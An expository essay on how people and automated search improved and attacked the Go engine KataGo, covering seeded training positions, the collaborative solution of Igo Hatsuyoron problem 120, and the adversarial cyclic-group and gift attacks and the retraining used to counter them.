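Inputs of this kind are available in every position, during training and in play, whereas a seeded position affects the finished program only through what the network learned from it. But a programmer can write such an input only for a question that a short procedure can answer on any board, such as whether a ladder works, and not for one like whether an opening is good for Black. The liberty inputs also count only up to three liberties, so the network must evaluate larger groups without their help, including the large loops it was counting wrongly.

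Expert knowledge influenced the network's design too. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu, a dan-level amateur, recalls that AlphaZero's network had no component that could process the whole board at once. Go players know that a local decision can depend on a ko in the opposite corner. Wu added a simple way to combine information from the whole board within a single layer, and KataGo became much stronger.

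The ladder input doesn't prevent every mistake about ladders. In *KataGo Ladder Blindness*, in late 2021, the forum user sunshower reported a position from a game between KataGo and another engine, Leela Zero. KataGo's highest-rated 40-block network chose a losing move even after more than 500,000 playouts (simulated continuations), because it wrongly expected a ladder to work a few moves later. Sunshower had found the position about six months earlier and waited to see whether ordinary training would correct the mistake, but it hadn't. Surprisingly, the final network from the previous training run, in June 2020, handled the position without difficulty.

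Wu replied that KataGo was misreading a deep tactic for breaking the ladder, and that he would see whether the position could be useful for training. The case suggests that a network can lose a skill as it trains, even while its rating rises. So positions are worth keeping as tests after the program has learned them.

Players still collect such errors. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, told Frank Lantz in a 2026 interview that members of the Computer Go Discord, an online chat community, are eager to see positions that KataGo gets wrong because they want them for training. Players can find these positions while reviewing their own games. Most of the examples Morse had in mind involve very complicated questions of whether a group can live.

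A user can also correct KataGo temporarily, without retraining its network. An experimental option added in October 2025, off by default, stores evaluations during an analysis session. If the user steps forward through a variation until KataGo finds the move it had missed, and then steps back, the search is much more likely to find that move from the earlier position.

### The flying dagger

One of the first faults Wu tried to repair with outside positions was in an opening called Mi Yuting's flying dagger, after a Chinese professional. Early networks often played this extremely complicated joseki badly. According to KataGo's *Releases*, Wu added a setting in March 2020 that made KataGo avoid the opening. This helped KataGo win games but didn't help people who wanted to analyse the opening, since the network still misjudged it.

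KataGo's 2020 training run lasted 157 days. Wu used no outside data for the first 117 days, though he allowed the special inputs for ladders and liberties. He then began to experiment with human games and other outside material, which supplied 5% to 10% of the training as seeded or hint positions, but all the training games were still self-play. By June, he had experimental networks that he hoped understood the flying dagger significantly better.

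Wu warned that these networks might be slightly weaker than their predecessors in some tests of pure self-play. He suggested that they may have had to "spend effort" on shapes that rarely arise when KataGo plays itself. He hoped that they would do better against other opponents, but had not tested this. The ratings that KataGo's developers published for networks of three sizes are consistent with his caution:

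| Stage of the 2020 run | Day | 20-block network | 30-block network | 40-block network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before outside positions | 117 | 1529 | 1643 | 1687 |
| With outside positions | 145.5 | 1539 | 1648 | 1690 |
| After the learning rate was also lowered | 157 | 1645 | 1908 | 1919 |

The developers attributed the large final gains to lowering the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes in response to each batch of data. In the four weeks before those gains, the 40-block network had gained only 3 Elo points, compared with 74 in the three weeks before that.

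KataGo's nearly flat rating doesn't show whether the outside positions slowed its progress or whether the repair worked. The network may have been close to the limit of what it could learn at the old rate, and there was no parallel run without outside positions for comparison. The ratings also came from games against other KataGo networks, which had mostly learned from the same kind of self-play and would seldom have tested the new knowledge.

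Wu kept using outside data in the public training run that began in November 2020. KataGo's documentation describes such data as unnecessary for reaching the top level of play, but mildly helpful against some opponents and noticeably helpful for analysis. The benefit for analysis makes sense because people often want to analyse positions that KataGo would never have reached by itself.

Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer engine, which was trained without the special positions, offers an informal comparison. The engine was just short of superhuman. *Vision transformer*, a web page about their work, reports that it beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional, but lost its first game to Ryan Li, a 4-dan.

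Li started the flying dagger at move 8. The engine made several small errors, then larger ones at moves 34, 36 and 38, according to KataGo's analysis. Li had a considerable advantage by move 61 and won. For the rematch, he agreed to avoid the opening. The engine's play gave him a chance to enter it at move 11, but he declined, and the engine won a long, close game.

The first game shows that the old weakness recurred in a strong engine that learned without KataGo's positions. This supports Wu's view that ordinary self-play doesn't prepare a program well for the flying dagger. But the evidence is only one game with the opening and one without, and the engine also differed from KataGo in its architecture and amount of training. KataGo's training switched to transformers in August 2026, which would allow a closer comparison.

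The seeding with cyclic groups began in December 2022, according to *Positional adversarial training*. It corrected most of the misjudged positions but did not remove the underlying weakness.

Training on a narrower set of positions can make a network forget other things. In 2023, Wu trained a network for the 9-by-9 board, using several months of games that began from many positions, including blind spots people had identified, human games and lines from an earlier failed attempt at an opening book. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* reports that this network was sometimes up to 200 Elo points stronger on that board than the main networks. But its judgement was worse on the full board, where it seemed to have forgotten some important joseki. Wu also expected it to have some new blind spots on the 9-by-9 board.

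### A week of training on one Go problem

The most thorough collaboration between people and KataGo concerned a single Go problem, number 120 in Igo Hatsuyōron. Inoue Dōsetsu Inseki, head of one of Japan's leading Go schools, compiled this collection of 183 problems in 1713 for his best students. Problem 120 fills the whole board. Black moves first, and the task is to find the result if both sides play perfectly.

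The problem centres on a hanezeki, an extremely rare shape in which one player has a string of more than a dozen stones in atari, with only one liberty left. The opponent could capture it at once but would then lose a larger race to capture other groups. In ordinary games, a large group in atari is nearly always as good as captured, so engines trained on those games misjudge the position badly. Some choices affect the result 100 moves later.

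People had spent many years on the problem. The site Igo Hatsuyôron 120 records the work of three amateurs from Germany and the United Kingdom, including the site's author, Thomas Redecker. Redecker had also publicised how modern engines failed on the problem. In 2019, Wu contacted him and began to train KataGo on it. Wu described the experiment on the blog of the trading firm Jane Street.

Wu started with the strongest network from his June 2019 run and trained it for a week on 28 graphics processors. At first, half of the self-play games were ordinary and half began from the problem. The games that began from the problem were much shorter because the board was already partly full, so he soon raised their share to about 70%. The remaining 30% preserved KataGo's ability to play normal Go.

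About a sixth of the problem games, or 12% of all games, started from the original position. The rest, about 58% of all games, started from positions in earlier human solutions and, after the first few days, in some of KataGo's own preferred lines. Wu didn't tell KataGo which moves people thought best or who they thought was ahead.

Wu also had to decide how often to start games from each point in these variations. Variations branch, so most of the recorded positions come late in the game. If every position had two continuations, for instance, about half of the positions would be at the very end, with almost nothing left to play. He made each later position less likely to be chosen, so that games started from each stage about equally often.

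Wu also adjusted the points given to White as compensation. KataGo mainly tries to win, and a player who is 10 points ahead can waste a few and still win, but a solution to the problem has to get every point right. For each starting position, Wu therefore set this compensation to the value that KataGo currently estimated would make the game even, with a small random variation. A mistake of one or two points could then turn a win into a loss.

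By the end of the week, KataGo had learned most of the important tactics. It had repeatedly rediscovered human variations and then abandoned them. In the last few days it finally settled on the guzumi, a clumsy-looking move that people had already identified as part of the best line. This was useful but not fully independent confirmation, because the human solutions supplied so many starting positions that the guzumi was probably already on the board in many of the games.

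KataGo's new moves are better evidence of what it could find by itself. It departed from the human main line in three places. The best line known before ended with Black winning by 3 points, but KataGo estimated that with the new moves White would win by 2, or at least by 1. It also found apparent mistakes in some of the human side variations. Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional, helped with a preliminary analysis, and early human study tended to support the new moves.

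The network still made large errors in some lines and sometimes needed tens of thousands of playouts to settle on the right move. Wu called the experiment informal. He didn't know whether repeating it would give the same result, or how KataGo would have done if every problem game had started from the original position. The experiment therefore can't show how much the human variations helped.

### Thomas Redecker's corrections

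The amateurs then looked for errors in the new analysis. According to Igo Hatsuyôron 120's *Variations of Our Solution (IIIb)* (2021), they concluded that Black must play the guzumi earlier than in the 2019 network's analysis. Joachim Meinhardt, a member of the group, also found a line that the 2019 network didn't avoid. It ends in a triple ko, where three kos allow play to repeat forever and the game has no result.

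Another contributor, Karl Defontaines, had meanwhile begun a much longer training run, starting from a strong network from June 2020. Wu helped him set up the run and choose the first positions. After 11 months of training, mostly on two consumer graphics cards, Defontaines reported the result in February 2022 in *KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120*, posting as Friday9i.

Redecker's job was to find what the network still got wrong. He held the German rank of 1 kyu, just below the dan grades, and would have had no chance against KataGo in a normal game. But Friday9i described him as one of the world's best experts on this problem and called his contribution crucial. Defontaines regularly sent him a new version of the network. Redecker looked for weaknesses in it and supplied new positions around them. KataGo played games from those positions until it got them right, and Redecker then checked the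 next version.

The triple ko went through this process. The first version that Defontaines shared, in December 2020, favored an early guzumi, as the amateurs did. But if Black delayed it, the network still fell into the triple ko. Defontaines trained the network further on this position, and by the end of July 2021 it handled the fight better and made an important capture early, as Meinhardt had recommended.

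Redecker found a different kind of gap in June 2021, when he noticed that the players could reach a known fight by playing the moves in another order. The usual order was best for White, so KataGo had rarely explored the alternative. In a series of self-play games from this line, about half contained mistakes, and using more playouts didn't reliably reduce them. Redecker had to find the errors largely by his own analysis, because he couldn't trust the network's evaluations there. He wrote that it felt like the early days, before any program could help.

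After Defontaines added these games to the training material, the network played the line "incomparably better", in Redecker's words, though still not perfectly. This improvement is the clearest sign of what Redecker contributed, since self-play had neglected the line for an understandable reason and a person had to point it out. Because the line is worse for White than the usual one, correcting the network's play there may have little effect on the solution, but it makes the network more reliable for analysis.

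The solution of February 2022 has a main line of 205 moves and ends with White ahead by 1 or 2 points, depending on whether Black has already lost a stone when the problem begins. According to Igo Hatsuyôron 120, KataGo found the best line in less than four months and kept to it for seven more, despite several attempts to make it explore alternatives. The site calls the problem "potentially" solved and says that everyone may have overlooked a crucial move. KataGo's keeping to the same line for months within one training run is good evidence for the solution, but much weaker than a proof.

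Wu told Go Magic that, for a time, people and KataGo working together were "a little better than either one alone". The record supports this fairly well. In 2019 KataGo found moves that people had missed for years, and people then found errors that its training had not corrected. But nobody ran the same 11 months of training without Redecker's positions, so it's hard to say how much worse the network would have been, or whether it would have reached a different main line.

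### Two networks that expose each other's errors

Redecker later trained his own networks. He began with a 60-block network and in May 2024 started a 28-block one, using training data the larger network had generated. By July, the new network had caught up. As he explains in Igo Hatsuyôron 120's *The Non-Main-Semeai Solutions* (2026), he couldn't get hint positions to work, although Defontaines had used them. He needed another way to get his network to detect its mistakes.

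Redecker instead played his network against Defontaines's 40-block network, which had trained in a very different way. Each match has 16 games, one for each combination of two colours, four limits on thinking time or visits, and two search settings, one of which examines more moves but looks less deeply. When Redecker's network overestimates a line, the other network may reveal the error by beating it, and the games then become training data.

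This is much less work than finding each mistake by hand. Redecker had already said on the forum that he needed Defontaines's network to find his own network's mistakes. But the method works best when the two networks have different blind spots. Both are versions of KataGo trained heavily on the same problem, so they may share some errors that a game between them won't necessarily expose.

In both networks' analysis, the best result is a 2-point win for White when Black has already lost a stone. Their matches have also produced lines that Redecker wasn't looking for, which avoid the main capturing race but lead to the same score. He thinks some of them are probably valid solutions. In May 2026, he was still starting new matches from these variations and adding games from them to his network's training.

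## Who found the attack that beats superhuman Go engines, people or machines?

Redecker could tell his networks where to look because he was working on a single Go problem. The attack that Kellin Pelrine used against KataGo came from a much broader search, in which a program played from an empty board until it found a way to win. But people started that search, redirected it once and worked out what it had found. The 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues lists what each of its eleven authors did, so we can separate their work from the program's.

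### A position that people find easy

The project began with a board position that Michael Dennis, one of the authors, built by hand. Black has several separate columns of stones next to a large white group. If Black joins the columns, they surround and capture the white group, which wins the game. White can break through between two columns only by taking both of the empty points there, so Black can join them all by immediately connecting any two that White plays between, and otherwise connecting any two that are still apart.

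When KataGo played both sides from this position, Black lost 40% of the games. The team attributes these losses to Black having to follow the rule over many moves without a mistake. An engine that answered each threat correctly 95% of the time would survive ten threats only 60% of the time.

This position showed that KataGo could lose where a person would easily win, and the team says it inspired the project. The position is not itself an attack, because nothing like it would come up in a real game.

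### Training a player to beat one opponent

To find an attack that works from an empty board, the team modified the self-play procedure that had produced KataGo. Their adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not to imitate it. During training, the team could feed any position to KataGo's network and use the output, but they did not use the network's weights.

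Tony Wang, the Go novice who later beat the adversary by hand, invented the search that it used. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the searching player. This makes traps look useless, because a good opponent would avoid them. When it is the victim's turn in position $x$, Wang's search instead draws the next position $c$ at random from the victim's own policy:

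$$c \sim \hat\pi_{\text{victim}}(x)$$

Suppose a trap wins unless the victim plays one particular move, and the victim's policy gives that move a probability of 2%. An ordinary search that has found the saving move scores the trap as a loss, or −1. The adversary's search weights each outcome by the victim's probabilities and scores the trap at about 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−1) = 0.96, so the adversary sets it.

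This model of the victim leaves out the victim's own search, which will sometimes find the saving move. The team also tested a version that ran the victim's full search at each of the victim's turns, but that takes far more computation. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for the victim, choosing one move could take almost 2.5 million victim visits. The simpler version was good enough for the main results.

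The adversary's network started from random values and had 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the strongest KataGo network it faced. At first, it would have lost almost every game against that network. Adam Gleave, who managed the project, suggested a curriculum in which the adversary first played older, weaker versions of KataGo. It moved on to a stronger version whenever it won more than half of its games. In later stages, the opponent was always the strongest network, but with more and more search, and the adversary had to win 75% of its games to advance.

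### The passing attack and its fix

This search first found a trick with passing. A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. The adversary secured one corner, let KataGo take nearly everything else, placed a few hopeless stones in KataGo's area and passed. KataGo then passed as well and lost.

KataGo lost because of how computer Go counts territory. Under the rules the team used, an empty area belongs to a player only if every stone bordering it is that player's. The adversary's stray stones therefore cancelled most of KataGo's territory. Two human players would have agreed that those stones were dead and removed them, and KataGo would have won easily.

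Without search, KataGo lost 1,047 of 1,048 games this way. In a sample of 250 games, it predicted after its last move that it would win by an average of 134.5 points, even though it was one move away from losing by about 86. The adversary needed 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. But the attack no longer worked once KataGo searched with 32 visits a move.

An early version of the paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), reported only this attack. Some Go players doubted that it was a real exploit. Commenting on a forum post of the same title, one reader objected that KataGo would have won under the rules that people use, but later called the situation less clear-cut. The team replied that KataGo had trained under these computer rules more often than under any others, and that they had switched off its optional features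 for human-style play. So KataGo made a real mistake under the rules it was given, but the mistake had little to do with Go as people play it, which may be why nobody had noticed it.

Nora Belrose then patched KataGo's code so that the program could not pass while it had any legal move outside its own permanently safe territory. The adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against this version. But the patch sometimes forced KataGo to move when it should have passed, in local standoffs where whoever plays first loses stones, and another adversary learned to exploit this.

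After the fix removed the easy win, the team trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo, with Tom Tseng running the training. *Cyclic attack*, a page on the project's website, says they used the patch to force the adversary to learn "a more interesting attack".

### The cyclic attack

The new adversary won by capturing a large cyclic group that it had led KataGo to build. It used 600 visits a move in all of these matches:

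| KataGo's search | Version of KataGo | Adversary's result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Patched | Won 1,048 of 1,048 games |
| 4,096 visits | Patched | Won 95.7% of 1,052 games |
| 4,096 visits | Unpatched | Won 97.3% of 1,000 games |
| 1 million visits | Unpatched | Won 82% of 50 games |
| 10 million visits | Unpatched | Won 72% of 50 games |

Training this adversary took the equivalent of about 2,223 days of computing on a single V100 graphics processor, about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, which took at least 15,881 days. The adversary played only about a million games, less than 2% of KataGo's total, but many of them required a lot of computing because the victim was searching deeply. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% as much computing as KataGo, already won 94% of its games against the patched program with 4,096 visits.

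Pelrine, the team's Go expert, analysed one of the adversary's wins for *Game analysis*. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90% by move 9. At move 20 the adversary began a small square of stones in one quarter of the board, and by normal standards these stones were dead. At move 74 it started using them to encircle the KataGo stones around them, which eventually formed a loop. KataGo could have saved the loop at any time before move 189, using moves that someone who had played for only a few months might have found. It didn't, and lost by 83.5 points.

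In another game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning fell from 91% to below 1% between moves 248 and 250. It had risen above 99% by move 254, then dropped, recovered and dropped again before the adversary captured the loop at move 273.

Pelrine's analysis also helps explain how the adversary overcame KataGo's search. For a sample of games, the team identified the last position from which KataGo could still have won and counted the moves from there to the capture. The average was 6.4 moves for an earlier adversary, trained against victims with at most 256 visits, and 8.4 for the final adversary in its wins against KataGo with 10 million visits. The final adversary had learned to set traps that were harder to see in advance. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion.

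A stronger victim wasn't always harder to beat. Midway through training, the adversary had started to beat the strongest network without search but was doing worse against a much older one. Pelrine's analysis suggested that the older network made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners do, and that some of them happened to save the group even though the network hadn't detected the threat.

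### Why a loop of stones is hard to judge

David Wu hypothesizes that the network counts liberties by passing running totals along a group. On a straight chain, the totals that reach a stone from its left and right come from different stones, so adding them gives the correct count.

Suppose a black loop has three liberties left, none of them next to a particular stone. The total that reaches the stone from one side has come round the loop and includes all three. So does the total from the other side, and adding them gives six. If the totals go round again, the count becomes 12. Suppose also that the loop is in a race with a white group that has five liberties. Black will normally lose, three against five, but a network that counts six or more will predict that Black wins. Its policy will then give little probability to the moves that would save the loop.

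Loops are also an exception to the usual rules about eyes. A common rule of thumb is that an eye in the middle of the board is false if the opponent controls at least two of its four diagonal neighbours. A false eye usually doesn't help a group live, because the stones around it aren't all connected. The opponent can threaten to capture some of them, and their owner may have to fill in the eye to save them.

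A shape called the two-headed dragon has two eyes that look false but work as real ones. The group forms a loop through both eyes, so stones that seem to be separated at one eye are connected through the rest of the loop. The opponent can't capture part of the group without filling both eyes, so the whole group lives. Wu told Go Magic that people can misjudge the shape at first too, but usually understand it quickly once someone explains it. The dragon is safer than it looks, whereas the loops in the attack were in more danger than KataGo estimated. In both cases, a rule that works for ordinary groups fails because the group connects back to itself.

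There is strong evidence that the loop itself matters. Wang and colleagues built a position where changing the colours of a few stones completed or broke a loop without affecting the score, the liberties, the safety of any group or the best next moves. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two boards very differently. In the strongest network, the difference was especially clear in a few parts of the 26th layer.

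It's less certain that repeated counting is the cause. In the February 2023 forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, RobertJasiek questioned whether anyone could know what the network had learned without taking it apart. Wu replied, "Definitely it's not proven!" His evidence came mostly from editing positions and watching how KataGo's predictions for each point changed. He had also trained smaller networks with fewer layers and found that information about an eye reached only so far along a group. Beyond that distance, the networks no longer predicted that the stones were definitely alive.

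These experiments make it plausible that the network passes information along groups step by step, but they don't show that it counts the same liberty twice. *Adversarial policies in Go* concludes that convolution isn't the root cause, because the transformer engine described earlier also had the weakness. A transformer could in principle learn a similar shortcut, but nobody seems to have shown that it does.

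### What Pelrine learned from the games

The adversary's knowledge was stored in a network that only knew how to choose moves. Pelrine studied its games and turned them into a plan that a person could follow:

1. Build a small group inside the area where the engine is strong, and let or lure the engine into surrounding it.
2. Surround the engine's surrounding stones, which now form a loop.
3. Make the capture certain before the engine detects the danger and defends.
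4. Meanwhile, secure enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

He then used the plan without computer help during play. *Human games* reports that he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was the strongest bot available on the KGS Go server at the time. In the game he lost, he still captured the loop, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

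Under the Elo formula, a score of 14–1 corresponds to a lead of

$$400 \log_{10}\frac{14}{1} \approx 458 \text{ points}$$

The figure comes from only 15 games, so its 95% interval is wide, running from roughly 130 to 1,100 points. It measures how much one piece of knowledge helped against one opponent, not how good Pelrine is at Go. He would have had almost no chance against this bot in a normal game.

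Pelrine also beat JBXKata005 after giving it three, five and then nine handicap stones. With nine stones, a human professional would win almost every game against any opponent. The large handicap made the first step slightly harder, because the bot had already surrounded the area where Pelrine needed to build his inner group. But he still captured the bot's stones and won.

Pelrine beat KataGo and another strong engine, Leela Zero, with each using 100,000 visits a move, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits. The adversary had done much worse against Leela Zero, winning only 8 of 132 games, or 6.1%. The comparison isn't exact, because Leela Zero had up to 40,000 visits a move in those games. The adversary's search also still modelled KataGo, so it kept predicting the wrong replies. Even so, the gap suggests that Pelrine had learned something more general than the adversary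 had. He could adapt the plan when a different engine responded differently, while the adversary had only trained against KataGo.

The method probably requires some skill. Pelrine was a 6-dan amateur, one level below the top amateur rank. TechSpot's *Human Go player thoroughly beats AI* reported his remark that learning the method was "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult". But a participant in RobertJasiek's thread said that a 5-kyu player, much weaker than Pelrine, had reported using the exploit successfully about two months earlier.

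Commenters on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* disagreed about whether this counts as people beating the engine. One argued that people were only carrying out a strategy that a KataGo-style program had found using a lot of computation. The post's author compared it to using a computer to prepare for a chess game, and asked whether anyone would say that the computer had won. That comparison is a reasonable way to decide who won Pelrine's games, because he chose every move himself. But it doesn't settle who discovered the attack, since the computer did far more in that discovery than check a person's idea.

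### What people already knew about loops

KataGo had been public since 2019, and professionals and amateurs used it constantly, yet Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting either weakness. They took this as a sign that automated attacks may be important for finding faults that ordinary use doesn't reveal.

But Wu already knew that engines misjudged cyclic groups. He wrote in RobertJasiek's thread that the weakness "was first found, in like 2020 or 2021". He had tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and, he thought, MiniGo at the time, and all of them made the same mistakes. Wang's team learned this only after training the adversary.

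These two facts are compatible, because a player can know that an engine misjudges a position without being able to reach that position in a game. The engine chooses half of the moves, and large loops are very rare in normal play. As far as the team knew, nobody had realised that an opponent could produce them consistently and win. The adversary found a way to do this from an empty board without any information about loops.

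So people found the fault before a machine found the attack. A strong player who had read about the misjudgement in 2021 might have been able to work out the attack, since it takes only a few sentences to describe. But players had little reason to try, because the misjudgement looked like one of many oddities in rare positions, and the attack requires an opening that any good player would reject. The adversary program had no built-up preference against such openings, and it could keep playing after losing a very large number of games.

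People had limited success with simpler attacks. Belrose programmed several, including one that played random moves as near the edge as possible and one that mirrored KataGo's moves. The edge attack won 45% of its games as White against unpatched KataGo without search. None of the attacks worked well once KataGo had even four visits a move, and they almost never beat the patched version. They were partly based on what the trained adversary did, so they weren't an independent human attempt, but they show that copying an adversary's strange style isn't enough to win reliably.

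### Is the attack a curiosity?

Nate Morse, the Go teacher, told Lantz in *go lives* that he finds such attacks "kind of boring". In his view, they exploit only the current version of KataGo, whose developers can train it on whatever it got wrong, and they have little to do with Go. He noted that Shin Jin-seo hadn't used one in his 2026 match, and thought it would have been "lame" if he had. This view is fair for a contest, where spectators want to see good play, but less convincing for the engine, because someone who relies on KataGo's analysis needs to know where it fails.

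On *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, the commenter who had credited the strategy to a KataGo-style program also suggested that the attack showed a problem with one particular engine, since the adversary had done so poorly against Leela Zero. A member of the team replied with several kinds of evidence:

- The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, without any training against either. Its wins came from capturing loops. A player who scored 3.5% against the top-ranked human would be among the best 250 in the world, but this adversary lost to a novice.
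- Pelrine had beaten Leela Zero by hand with the same plan.
- A video showed two strong Chinese engines, FineArt and Golaxy, misjudging positions with loops in the same way as KataGo.

The commenter then withdrew the objection. The video was the weakest part of the reply because it showed only prepared positions. An engine might misjudge a loop but rarely let an opponent build one. But *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* reports that other players later beat both FineArt and another engine, Sai, in actual games.

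The transfer shows that the weakness wasn't a bug in KataGo's code or an accident of one training run. It doesn't show that other kinds of AI system have similar faults, since all of these engines follow roughly the same design and learned the same game. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The transfer also doesn't settle Morse's point about retraining, although the first attempt at retraining stopped the original adversary but not a retrained one.

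Morse also pointed out that the loop attack became famous because it was easy for people to understand, and that an engine's other weaknesses may not be. The adversary's training games support this. Pelrine reviewed samples from different stages and could explain most of what he saw. Before the adversary learned to use loops, for instance, it won by surrounding large groups with stones that KataGo could have captured but didn't. But in the earliest games, when it was already beating a weak version of KataGo, he found no consistent strategy that a person could understand. If training had stopped there, he would have had nothing to explain to other players or to try against Leela Zero.

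## Did training on hand-made positions remove the weakness?

Nate Morse dismissed the loop attack partly because KataGo's developers can train the program on whatever it gets wrong. David Wu had started doing this in mid-December 2022 through adversarial training, which means training a system on the attacks or positions that made it fail. He hand-picked games from the cyclic adversary's records and used them as seeded and hint positions, so that some of KataGo's self-play games began with the attack already under way.

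Wu also spent several hours writing what he called contrastive examples. In a message that Wang and colleagues reprint, he said they showed the same group with different numbers of liberties, or with different numbers of eyes that look false but are real. The loop dies in every game that the adversary wins, so a network trained only on those games might learn that loops are always dead and misjudge the safe ones. If two positions differ by one liberty and have opposite results, the network has to use the liberties to tell them apart.

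Wu estimated that about 0.08% of self-play games would involve the hand-made positions, and he didn't know whether so few would have any effect. Online players later found other arrangements of loops that KataGo misjudged. As Wu added these, the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

### The original adversary stops winning

The training worked against the adversary that had prompted it, but slowly. According to Tseng and colleagues, KataGo needed several hundred million training steps before the adversary's win rate fell sharply. Before the training, the adversary had won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the research team's website, reports that the adversary won 118 of 2,000 games (5.9%) against a May 2023 network, also playing without search. The December 2023 network never lost to it.

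The May 2023 network was also larger than the one in the first test and had trained for another eleven months, only the last five of which included the new positions. But Wang and colleagues saw the adversary's win rate fall against networks of several sizes. They also compared the internal workings of nine versions of the 40-block network on a board with a loop. The two versions that had trained on the new positions differed from the originally attacked version much more than the other six did. The early layers had hardly changed. In layer 26, the parts that changed most were the ones that reacted when the researchers broke a loop by changing a single stone. The training therefore seems to have changed how the network handled loops, not only its general strength.

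### The adversary adapts

A defence that stops a fixed opponent may still fail against one that can respond to it. Wang and colleagues tested this with an adaptive attack, meaning one developed after the defence is in place. They trained the original adversary for another 168 million steps against the May 2023 network.

The retrained adversary won 188 of 400 games (47%) when KataGo used 4,096 visits a move. With 100,000 visits, KataGo still lost 7 of 40 games (17.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 33%). The original adversary had won 97% of games against the unrepaired network at 4,096 visits, so the repair roughly halved the success rate of a well-prepared attacker. The new attack still captured a loop, but in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

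### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues next attacked the December 2023 network, which had trained on loop positions for a year. They started one adversary from an early version of the original, saved before it had learned to use loops, in the hope that it would find something else. It found a way to make KataGo give away two stones for nothing:

1. KataGo has a single stone next to an adversary group that is nearly dead. It adds a second stone beside the first, for no good reason.
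2. The adversary plays one stone and captures both.
3. KataGo would like to recapture that one stone. But this would return the board to exactly how it stood before the gift, and under the positional superko rule no move may recreate an earlier board position.
4. KataGo has to play elsewhere. The adversary uses the time to make a second eye, and its dead group comes back to life.

In a game described in *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24, but it lost by 10.5 points. At move 344 it gave away stones, which revived a group at the top of the board, and at move 366 it did the same on the left. A human player would not have given away those stones.

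The mistake is strange because KataGo's network has an input that marks moves the superko rule forbids. But that input covers only the current turn, and the forbidden recapture comes two moves after the gift. Even without the rule, the gift would gain KataGo nothing.

This adversary won 91% of its games against KataGo with 512 visits, well above the 64 or so at which the December 2023 network becomes superhuman. Its training, including the early version it started from, took about 6% as much computing as KataGo's. But its success fell sharply once KataGo had more than about 1,000 visits. Kellin Pelrine could copy the attack by hand only when KataGo used a single visit, and several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. He suspects the attack works only if KataGo searches the area enough to favor the gift, but not enough to detect what follows. A program can balance those two conditions more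 precisely than a person.

The gift adversary won no games against the June 2022 network, even when that network had only four visits. Wu found that older networks also misjudged positions from the gift games. He thought it more likely that the fault was old, and that the adversary had specialised in leading one particular network into it, than that KataGo had acquired the fault since June 2022, perhaps even from the repair.

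### A second repair and a bigger loop

The team trained another adversary against a succession of KataGo networks released between August and December 2023. This adversary won 65% of its games against the December network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It still captured loops, but it built almost the same shape inside the loop every time. The researchers suspected that the repair had blocked many variations and forced the adversary into a narrower attack.

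They told Wu about both attacks, and in February 2024 he added positions from them to KataGo's training. The training took effect faster this time. Against the May 2024 network, the gift adversary lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits, and the narrow cyclic attack's win rate fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues then took the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it further against the May 2024 one. This took 293 GPU-days (days of computing on one V100 graphics processor). The retrained adversary built a bigger, more elongated loop. It won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536, and its win rate was still rising when they stopped the training to save money. The training needed so few GPU-days because the adversary they started from had already been trained for 3,378.

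Pelrine learned both of these cyclic attacks and used them against KataGo's December 2023 network. The narrow one was much harder to copy. He needed more than 20 attempts to win with it at 512 visits, and he succeeded only after disguising his last threat to the loop. That move also threatened to cut off a valuable string of stones attached to the loop, so it would have been natural even for a player who wasn't trying to capture the loop. The attack with the bigger loop worked on his third attempt, with KataGo at 4,096 visits. KataGo had become harder for a person to beat with the old attack, but a person who studied the newest one could still win.

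### Nine rounds of automated attack and defence

Wu's method waits for somebody to find a failure. Tseng and colleagues also tried to automate the whole cycle, which they call iterated adversarial training. They began with the unrepaired 2022 network and the original adversary. In each round they did the following:

1. They trained KataGo until it stopped improving against the latest adversary. It played 18% of its training games against that adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength.
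2. They froze the improved KataGo and trained the adversary to beat it, stopping when the adversary won most of its games at a chosen level of search or had used up its budget.

Using 256 visits, each new version of KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it trained on. But it rarely won all of them, even though these adversaries are very weak players. With only a few visits, it still often lost.

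After nine rounds, the last adversary still won 59% of its games against the last version of KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. All nine adversaries attacked loops, but they varied the loop's size and location and especially the stones inside it. Some left a large group there, some used kos, and the ninth ended up using a small diamond. A person who knew how to stop one of these attacks could almost certainly stop them all.

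The team also trained two new adversaries against the final KataGo without using any of the intermediate versions. One left many of its own stones where KataGo could capture them on the next move. It then threatened to cut the loop at a bamboo joint, a shape players normally consider a very secure connection. KataGo protected the joint and so lost the whole loop. This adversary won 81% of its games at 512 visits. The other began each game by passing several times and won 91%. But at 4,096 visits they won only 4% and 5%, and further training didn't seem to help.

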